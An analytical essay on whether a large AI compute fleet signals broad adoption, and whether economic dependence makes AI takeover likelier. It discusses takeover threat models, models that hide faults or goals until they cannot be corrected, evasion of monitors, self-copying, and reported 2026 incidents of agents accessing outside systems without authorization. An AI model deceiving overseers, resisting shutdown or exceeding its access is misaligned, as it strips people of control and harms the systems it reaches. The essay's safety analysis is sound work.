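Karnofsky's argument requires a very large fleet. According to step 6 of the demand argument, such a fleet is a sign that AI is already embedded in the economy. The more often large fleets would appear without broad adoption, the weaker that sign is.

### A worked example

Suppose that a fleet counts as large if it can run 100 million copies of a leading model, probably more than the present fleet can. Suppose also that the future will be one of four kinds of world:

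- Broad adoption: firms and households across the economy use AI every day and pay for it.
- Narrow but rich demand: a few industries, such as software, pay for most AI use.
- Speculative overbuilding: investors pay for chips in the hope of customers who have not yet come.
- State building: governments pay for most of the chips.

Let P(W) be the probability of world W before anyone knows the size of the fleet, and P(large | W) the chance of a large fleet in that world. The conditional probability of broad adoption, given a large fleet, is then

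P(broad | large) = P(broad) × P(large | broad) / Σ [P(W) × P(large | W)]

where the sum runs over all four worlds. The starting probabilities and chances in the table are invented to show how the calculation works.

| World | Starting probability | Chance of a large fleet | Product | Probability given a large fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad adoption | 30% | 80% | 24% | 41% |
| Narrow but rich demand | 35% | 50% | 17.5% | 30% |
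| Speculative overbuilding | 25% | 60% | 15% | 26% |
| State building | 10% | 20% | 2% | 3% |

Learning that the fleet is large raises the probability of broad adoption from 30% to 41%. The increase is small because the other three worlds also produce large fleets, on average 49% of the time.

The next table shows the results of halving one input at a time while holding the others fixed, except that halving the starting probability of broad adoption raises the other starting probabilities in proportion.

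| Input halved | Probability of broad adoption given a large fleet |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Starting probability of broad adoption | 22% |
| Chance of a large fleet under broad adoption | 26% |
| Chance under narrow demand | 48% |
| Chance under speculative overbuilding | 47% |
| Chance under state building | 42% |

The answer depends most on the starting probability of broad adoption, so two people who disagree about that probability will still disagree after they see the fleet. The size of the fleet could settle the question only if the alternatives to broad adoption almost never produced a large one. If each alternative had a 5% chance of doing so, a large fleet would make broad adoption 87% likely.

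A defender of step 6 therefore has to show that large fleets are rare without broad adoption, as well as common with it. Speculators eventually run out of money, and governments own few of today's chips. Narrow demand is harder to rule out because paying customers can support a fleet indefinitely.

### How few customers pay for most AI use

Business spending on AI is already very concentrated. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that the top 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's business revenue. Firms in this group typically spent $10,200 per employee in October 2026, compared with $801 for firms in the top 10% and $16.32 for the median firm. Ramp's lead economist called this "a level of concentration risk unseen in any other software category we track," according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers*.

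Spending is also concentrated in engineering teams, which accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Programmers working with agents can use a lot of computing power. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig* (2026) describes research in which agents' coding tasks used 1,000 times as many tokens as chatting about code. Caching probably makes the difference in computing power smaller than the difference in tokens.

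Ramp's data cover only payments that its own customers make by card or invoice. If a firm buys Claude through its Amazon account, the payment probably looks like ordinary cloud spending. But Anthropic's own figures also show that a small share of customers accounts for most of the spending. According to Sacra's investor research page *Anthropic*, the 11,900 or so customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue. They paid an average of about $2.2 million each, while the other 40 million or so customers paid an average of about $230. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026) reports that about 250 customers paid at least $10 million each.

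Anthropic is becoming less dependent on its largest customers. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, the five largest together provided 21%.

Some large customers resell AI to many people, so a few customers can account for many users. The programming tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot brought in about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $5 billion in annual revenue at one point in 2025, PYMNTS reports. That share matches that of the two unnamed customers in the filing, although Anthropic has not confirmed who they are. The users of both tools are mostly programmers, so counting them would increase the number of users much more than the range of work AI is used for.

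Resale through cloud companies doesn't explain the concentration. Amazon, Google and Microsoft handle 48% of Anthropic's sales, so at least one of them must handle 16% or more. Since no customer accounted for more than 10% of sales in the first nine months of 2026, the filing must count each buyer who goes through a cloud company as a separate customer.

Firms that employ a small share of the world's working-age people could pay for a much larger fleet than today's. If every customer spent as much on AI per employee as the typical firm in Ramp's top 1%, about $122,000 a year, firms with only 2.2 million employees in total could provide the AI industry's present revenue of about $275 billion. Firms with 23 million to 35 million employees, less than 1% of the world's working-age people, could provide the $2.8 trillion to $4.3 trillion a year that a 160-gigawatt fleet would need.

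Those firms would have to earn the money by selling something to everybody else. Most people might then depend on software that AI wrote without using AI themselves. They would be exposed to AI's mistakes but have little experience working with it.

### Four meanings of "embedded"

The word "embedded" can mean that AI has many users, that customers spend a lot on it, that it can act without approval, or that it is hard to remove. AI can be embedded in one of these senses but not another. For example, a bank might let a small, cheap model approve loans and then find it very hard to replace. That model would have great authority but need hardly any chips. The size of the fleet is closely related only to spending, including spending by investors and governments.

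The best data are on the number of users. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, and that about 41% of individuals said in November that they used generative AI for work. Surveys like these measure whether people use AI, but not how much their work would suffer without it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks, but only early and mixed evidence of gains across the whole economy.

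Nobody publishes a count of AI systems that can act without a person's approval. Ramp's finding that AI use falls on Sundays shows when agents work, not whether they need approval. An agent that an employee starts on Tuesday may have full control of a database, while one that runs all weekend may only write drafts for someone to check on Monday.

Even the evidence on working hours is mixed. Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, which tracks public code, found that agents submitted only 13.5% fewer pull requests (proposed changes to a program) on weekend days than on weekdays. Public code includes many hobby projects, so it probably reflects how businesses use agents less well than Ramp's data does.

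Other evidence also suggests that people still supervise AI agents closely. At OpenAI, over half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to figures relayed by Tunguz. Shoppers also seem reluctant to let AI buy things for them. OpenAI began letting people buy goods inside ChatGPT in September 2025 but scaled this back the following March, Freedom Bunker reports. People involved said it had not driven sales. Visits to American shopping sites from AI services doubled on Black Friday 2026, but these came from people who clicked links and did the buying themselves.

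The data on removal are contradictory, partly because replacing one supplier is much easier than giving up AI. CIOtrends' *Kolik utrácíte za AI?* (2026) reports that firms in Ramp's top 1% use a median of eight AI suppliers, compared with about two at the median firm. In *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026), Ramp concludes that heavy users are not locked in to one supplier. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market, but that doesn't mean it could do without AI.

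However, 47% of 500 American executives polled by the automation company Zapier said that their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day, according to ITPro. Zapier sells tools that connect companies' software, so it benefits from concern about relying on one supplier. The result is also hard to reconcile with the $16 a month that the median firm on Ramp spends per employee, though a cheap service can still be essential.

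A real interruption would be better evidence than a poll. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic received an order to block foreign nationals from its top models, and it could comply in time only by switching them off for everyone. Jan Karstens, the technology chief of the software company Avantra, told ITPro that teams prepared to lose any model barely noticed, while everyone else had to scramble. This is one executive's account, and other models remained available, so it is weak evidence of how firms would cope if all their AI stopped.

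### Adoption can lag behind the fleet

Even if broad adoption eventually follows a large fleet, it may take years. In May 2026, the median firm on Ramp spent $11.38 per employee a month on AI. By October it spent 43% more, a pace of about 2.4 times a year, while the world's AI computing power grows 3.3 times a year. At that pace, the median firm would take about four and a half years to reach the $801 that firms in the top 10% already spend.

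That projection is rough. AI prices are falling, so spending understates the growth in use, but Ramp has also added suppliers to its estimates since the spring, which may explain part of the increase. Some departments' share of spending can also change quickly. Customer support rose from 0.8% of the spending that Ramp could classify in June to 13.3% in October.

New customers may contribute less to growth than they used to. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* suggests that adoption has reached the "top of the S-curve," so further growth would have to come mainly from heavier use by firms that already pay. If so, the fleet could keep growing while the number of firms using AI hardly changes.

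Customers can also be slow to use the most capable models. Kharazian found that in its first month, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. He attributes this to its high price. His sample leaned toward technology firms, so use among other businesses was probably lower.

A developer can use a new model before its customers depend on it. For example, if Anthropic succeeded in using AI to improve AI, an internal system could greatly affect what AI can do while most firms were still using older models for simple tasks.

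Important internal work may need very few chips. Sacra reports that in September 2026, about 950 of Anthropic's Claude agents searched biological data for 21 hours and helped to identify a new enzyme system. They used 210 million tokens. Even if a customer had paid Fable 5.1's output price of $50 per million for every token, the work would have cost only $10,500. A reader could learn little about work like this from the size of the fleet or the number of paying customers.

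### What narrow demand still brings

A defender of step 6 can make the weaker claim that a developer can't build a huge fleet in isolation. Even if only a few industries pay for AI, the developer still has outside users, contracts and investors. Thousands of firms try its models on real work and can complain or leave when the models fail. Cloud companies that sell Claude also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, according to *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026).

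Raising money from the public adds to the scrutiny, because a company must then disclose information that it could keep private if it were funded by its founders. In *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, Muppidi and Hirsch count 94 pages of risk factors in the company's 335-page filing, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." The filing also disclosed the concentration of revenue, the supply contracts and the founders' voting control.

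Customers and investors mostly scrutinize products and finances. Customers can test the model they buy, but not one that the developer keeps for itself. Investors look for risks to the company's earnings, which only partly overlap with the dangers its systems pose. thezvi complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

Outside users can cause problems as well as reveal them. Sacra reports an estimate by Anthropic that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic evidently monitors its customers closely enough to make this estimate, but it had still served those who broke its rules.

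The size of the fleet is also little evidence for the weaker claim that paying customers, whether many or few, support most of it. In the worked example, learning that the fleet is large raises the probability of this claim from 65% to 71%. Payment records are better evidence because they distinguish customers' money from investors' and show which industries it comes from. For the present fleet, they show substantial outside use, concentrated in software. This supports the defender's claim that developers face outside scrutiny of what they sell, but not the claim that most of the economy depends on AI.

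## Whether economic dependence on AI makes takeover easier or harder

If most of the economy comes to depend on AI, takeover could become harder or easier, depending mainly on whether people find dangerous faults before the systems become too powerful to stop or too expensive to switch off.

The chance of takeover is u × a × s, where u is the chance that a dangerous fault goes unnoticed, a is the chance that systems with an unnoticed fault together have enough power to take control, and s is the chance that people then fail to stop them in time. The table uses invented probabilities to show how dependence could change the result.

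| World | u | a | s | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little dependence on AI | 40% | 20% | 25% | 2% |
| Heavy dependence, and use exposes most faults | 5% | 40% | 50% | 1% |
| Heavy dependence, and most faults stay hidden | 30% | 40% | 50% | 6% |

In this example, dependence raises a × s fourfold, from 5% to 20%, so it makes the world safer only if it also cuts u from 40% to less than 10%.

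### How people could lose control

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) sets out a chain of premises and gives each a probability. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) summarizes the premises, which include that some AI systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, business strategy and persuasion, that some capable systems with the wrong goals seek power, and that the combined effect of their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity. Carlsmith puts less weight than some other writers on a very rapid rise in ability or on one developer dominating the world, so his argument can apply to an economy in which many companies' systems have worked for years. Dependence matters most at the last step, because people might correct early cases of power-seeking before they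 add up to a loss of control.

In the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a world that already uses AI widely. Companies and governments use it to pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as raising profit or reducing reported crime, and the results increasingly differ from what people want. Some systems may also learn to seek influence. They make themselves useful and look harmless so that people give them more responsibility, then stop cooperating once people could no longer recover from a widespread failure. Christiano considers such wide use less likely the faster AI improves. If progress were fast enough, he would expect much the same problems inside a single AI lab, so a takeover does not require an economy that depends on AI.

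*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that comes from dependence itself. People lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI replaces them in one role after another, even if no AI system plans a takeover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A stall in chip purchases would slow that progress, although firms could keep handing work to the systems they already had.

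### Finding faults while they are small

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the idea that it is a separate, superintelligent species. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, explains their view of how technologies spread with three examples: building a new language model is invention, using it to make a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt that tool is diffusion. Most advances in generative AI so far count as invention, and diffusion has barely begun.

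If firms adopt AI slowly, they can try a system on minor work before they trust it with anything important. Heavy use also exposes rare faults that a developer's tests miss. A fault that appears once in a million tasks has about a 5% chance of not appearing in three million tasks, since (1 − 1/1,000,000)^3,000,000 ≈ 0.05. A popular AI service handles far more than that every day.

This calculation assumes that the fault is equally likely to appear in any task. The influence-seeking systems Christiano describes would behave well as long as people could correct them, so even billions of good results would reveal little about how they would act in a crisis. He also warns that people who are good at fixing small failures may never see a medium-sized one. Without that warning, they may be unwilling to pay for a more expensive remedy.

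A model can hide a fault in this way only if it already understands its situation well. Christiano finds this somewhat reassuring because training changes models gradually, so it might produce roughly the right behavior before a model is sophisticated enough to behave well in order to hide a fault. He still considers it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default.

A 2025 experiment at Anthropic suggests that finding a model's faults depends on the kind of access people have as well as how much they use the model. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify the objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. Four teams are a small sample, but the result suggests that customers' experience alone is a weak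 safeguard against faults of this kind.

Dependence can also reduce the attention people give each system. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agrees with an audience member that people are more likely to understand AI systems when there are fewer of them and more human labor goes into each deployment. Anthropic already runs five or six agents per employee on one internal platform. As use grows, developers have more evidence about how their systems behave but less time to examine each one.

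Slow diffusion may only delay the transfer of authority to AI. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Narayanan himself has described a future in which chief executives could leave most or all big decisions to AI. The extra years would help only if people used them to find the faults that matter.

### Rival systems and AI defenders

Defenders would also have AI. In September 2026, OpenAI used teams of agents to test whether AI could break out of its research environments. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI addressed before it resumed training. The company found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

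Competition between developers adds protection if their systems fail separately. Suppose that five companies' systems watch one another and that each has a 10% chance of failing in a crisis. If the failures are independent, all five fail together in one crisis out of 100,000. Now add a 2% chance of a common cause that disables all five. They then fail together in about 2% of crises, which is 2,000 times as often. For n systems, each with a chance q of failing by itself, and a chance c of a common cause,

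P(all fail) = c + (1 − c) × q^n

Adding more companies reduces q^n but leaves c unchanged.

AI systems already have several weaknesses in common. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and some also train on the output of rivals' models. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an emotionally volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and social media posts about Sydney became part of later training data, and a few lines of prompting can bring out similar behavior in models from other companies. In a 2025 study of more than 350 language models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

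Rival AI systems can also share a weakness if they rely on the same software. OpenAI's tests uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used by popular web software, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An attacker who exploited such a flaw could reach many companies regardless of whose AI they used.

Christiano expects an unrecoverable failure to come at a moment of weakness, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a few automated systems fail, and the disturbance exposes others to conditions unlike those in their training, so they fail too. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which deep integration of AI gradually weakens society until one event sets off a catastrophe.

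Christiano doubts that AI defenders would solve the problem. In his account, people can suppress influence-seeking systems only while they understand more than those systems do. After that, the defenders must also be AI systems, which are subject to the same pressures. OpenAI's tests show that AI can find weaknesses in computer security, but it is harder to find a hidden goal in a model that is better at deception than its examiners. A rival developer's defender would be more reliable if it were built with different data and methods, but commercial competition does little to ensure this.

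### Access, money and authority

An AI system that already runs a company's payments or computers would not have to break into them. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to give AI more of this control over time. AI systems work without rest and may come to make faster and better decisions than people, so firms that insist on close human oversight could lose business to firms that don't.

80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions* gives an example of the choice firms would face. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it and permanently give up the benefits of ideas they don't understand.

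Law and insurance can slow the transfer of authority to AI. In 1866, after decades of steam boiler explosions, engineers in Connecticut founded a company that both insured and inspected boilers. A common American safety code followed about fifty years later. This worked because boilers exploded one at a time, so insurers could afford each loss and learn from many of them. A fault in a widely used AI model could cause thousands of losses on the same day. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several insurers had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

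Regulators have begun to address dependence on technology suppliers. Since January 2025, European Union law has required banks and other financial firms to plan how they would leave the suppliers that support their most important work. Such plans help most when another supplier is ready to take over.

Paying customers can provide another safeguard. If an AI secretly diverted a large part of a busy fleet to its own purposes, the service would slow down and customers would complain. A small diversion would be much harder to notice. Epoch AI's estimates imply that 1% of Anthropic's reported 5 gigawatts could run about 25,000 to 120,000 frontier agents. Chips that serve customers also have spare capacity in quiet hours. In early 2026, Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on training, research and internal use, where customers wouldn't notice a slowdown. Customer complaints would therefore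 help expose millions of hidden copies at one company, but probably not tens of thousands.

### Losing influence without an attack

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, pay for labor is about 60% of economic output, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less and have less influence over what companies produce.

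The state would also need its citizens less. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to educate its people or listen to them, as already happens in some countries that depend on oil revenue. Governments also rely on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders, and AI could replace them. Companies that gained from these changes could spend their profits lobbying for more.

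The researcher Tom Davidson replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people could still own the companies and the chips. Income would then go to human owners, or governments could tax it and share it out. Davidson expects wealth and power to become concentrated. But he doubts that the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would lose control too, provided that their AI systems were truthful and did what the leaders wanted. These leaders would be few enough to coordinate, and their AI advisers could warn them.

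Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. By contrast, Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who personally estimates a 50% chance that people will gradually give up control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction.

In the discussion thread *Also very rough response*, one of the paper's authors replies that formal ownership can outlast real control. For example, Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the present king has almost no say in how the money is spent. It descends from bodies that collected money for medieval kings, who had a large say in how to spend it.

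Another participant objects that kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and later overthrew James II, and the French Revolution gave later British kings another reason to yield. On this view, the history looks more like a violent AI takeover in some countries followed by surrender in others. This is a good objection, but the threat of violence might matter less in an economy that could not function without AI. In Christiano's essay, military leaders issue an order one day and find that automated institutions do not carry it out.

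According to the thread, living on investments is also risky. A worker who loses her savings can still earn wages, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. If nobody could earn a living from work, everyone would, like the pensioner, depend on the state to protect their property or pay them an income.

Davidson also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, because people will understand it better once it has begun and will have more capable AI to help them. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a follow-up essay, lists leaving the matter to future AI as one way readers avoid the argument. Kulveit and colleagues also think that limits on AI would mostly work only temporarily, because the more profit a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. Extra time therefore helps only if people can still afford to reverse course when they recognize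 the problem.

### What it costs to switch AI off

Suppose that switching off a set of AI systems would cost C, and that leaving them on carries a probability p of causing harm H. Switching them off is worthwhile if

p × H > C, or p > C / H

If the possible harm is $10 trillion and a shutdown costs $50 billion, the shutdown is justified when the probability of harm exceeds 0.5%. If dependence on AI raises the cost of a shutdown to $2 trillion, the probability has to exceed 20%. People would then need much stronger evidence of danger before acting. A company may wait even longer, because it bears much of the cost of shutting down its own systems but only part of the harm they could do to others.

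Losing human control would be so harmful that even a tiny probability of it would justify a very expensive shutdown. But this argument helps only if the people in charge believe in the danger, and an intelligent system that wanted to stay on would have a strong reason to make the evidence look weak.

No economy has yet had to remove all its AI, but past failures and bans give some idea of the costs:

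- **Card payments, 2018.** A faulty switch in one of Visa's data centers disrupted card payments across Europe for about ten hours. A backup existed but did not take over properly. About 5.2 million transactions failed, around a tenth of those that people attempted.
- **Security software, 2024.** The company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and the airline Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.
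- **Chinese network equipment, from 2020.** The US government told small telecom companies to remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE. Congress first provided $1.9 billion, but the companies needed nearly $5 billion, and Congress did not approve the rest until December 2024.
- **Visa and Mastercard in Russia, 2022.** Both companies suspended their Russian operations after the invasion of Ukraine. Russian cards continued to work inside the country because Russia had built its own payment system after the companies cut off several of its banks in 2014.

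Switching AI off could resemble any of these cases. A sudden shutdown without a working backup would cause immediate disruption, as in the Visa and CrowdStrike failures. A planned removal would do less damage per day but could take years, as it did with the network equipment. Building a substitute in advance can help a lot, as it did in the Russian case.

Italy provided a small test with AI itself in April 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks after an order from the country's privacy regulator. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. Many Italians got around the block with tools that hid their location. Programmers adapted quickly, but they depended much less on AI in 2023 than in 2026. A block that people can easily evade would also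 not stop a dangerous system.

If one company's model has a fault, customers can switch to another company's, as firms that had prepared for an interruption found when Anthropic switched off its top models in the summer of 2026. If the fault affects every leading model, the only substitute is human labor. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace. After some years, too few people might be able to do the work, and a shutdown would then cost more the longer people had relied on AI.

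Some systems might be impossible to withdraw or shut down, however much people were willing to spend. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and a model that copied itself onto other computers would keep running after its developer closed down.

### The agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported incidents in 2026 in which test versions of their models accessed other organizations' platforms without authorization, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's responses to these incidents are the best documented.

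| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents attack the AI company Hugging Face |
| August | OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models |
| 20 September | OpenAI begins another pause after a research model gains limited internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training, with internet access blocked |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

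The warnings worked in several respects, and OpenAI acted without waiting for a disaster. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company moved resources to safety during the August pause. In September, it used the second pause to find and fix weaknesses in its defenses. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, describes OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons, even though rivals were competing for the same customers.

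Some of the faults were found late, however. The Straits Times reports that by 23 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. The company had been reviewing its models' past activity since July, so it probably learned of many of these incidents only after they happened. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

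The August repairs did not prevent further trouble. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that the September pause was OpenAI's second in three months. The pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI released a new version of Astra 50 days after confirming that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the new model's cybersecurity risk as "critical". It was also the company's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. At the same time, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

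Commercial pressure may have influenced the timing of the release, which came days before Anthropic's shares began trading and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. But seven weeks may also have been enough to fix the problem. Bloomberg quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra was not good enough at staying within its authorization or at telling users what kind of work it had done. If independent tests found that GPT-6.2 Astra was much better at both, that would suggest the warning had worked, but if it was about as bad, commercial pressure would be the more likely explanation for the release.

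The pauses in 2026 show that a developer will accept short delays to its future products to make repairs, but they are weak evidence that it would switch off a product that much of the economy relied on. OpenAI stopped training and internal use of its most advanced models, which delayed its work but left customers with the products they were using. Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, so closing its whole service for 11 days would have cost it about $1.5 billion, and its customers could have lost much more.

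### Evidence that would change the answer

Researchers can partly test whether dangerous faults become visible early. They can plant faults in models and measure how many of them inspectors find, as Anthropic did with the hidden objective. If inspectors kept finding nearly all of them as models became more capable, that would be more reason to expect u to be small. Developers could also publish the number of serious unauthorized actions per million hours of agent work and say who discovered each one. A falling rate would be reassuring if the developer's own monitors caught most cases immediately, but much less so if victims or later reviews kept finding cases the monitors had missed.

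Testers could measure whether rival companies' systems fail independently by giving them the same attacks and unusual situations. If two systems each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, they should fail together in 1% of tests. If they fail together in 6%, each is a poor safeguard against the other's failures. Tests would need to include the monitoring systems too, since a monitor that fails in the same cases as the model it watches adds little protection.

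Banks, hospitals and power companies could hold yearly drills to find out whether they can still switch AI off, measuring how long each takes to restore essential services and how much the interruption costs. The drills should sometimes remove every AI supplier at once, because removing only one mainly tests how quickly a firm can switch to another. Steady or falling recovery times would suggest that people were keeping the ability to work without AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. If these measures rose while recovery times lengthened, dependence would be making takeover easier.
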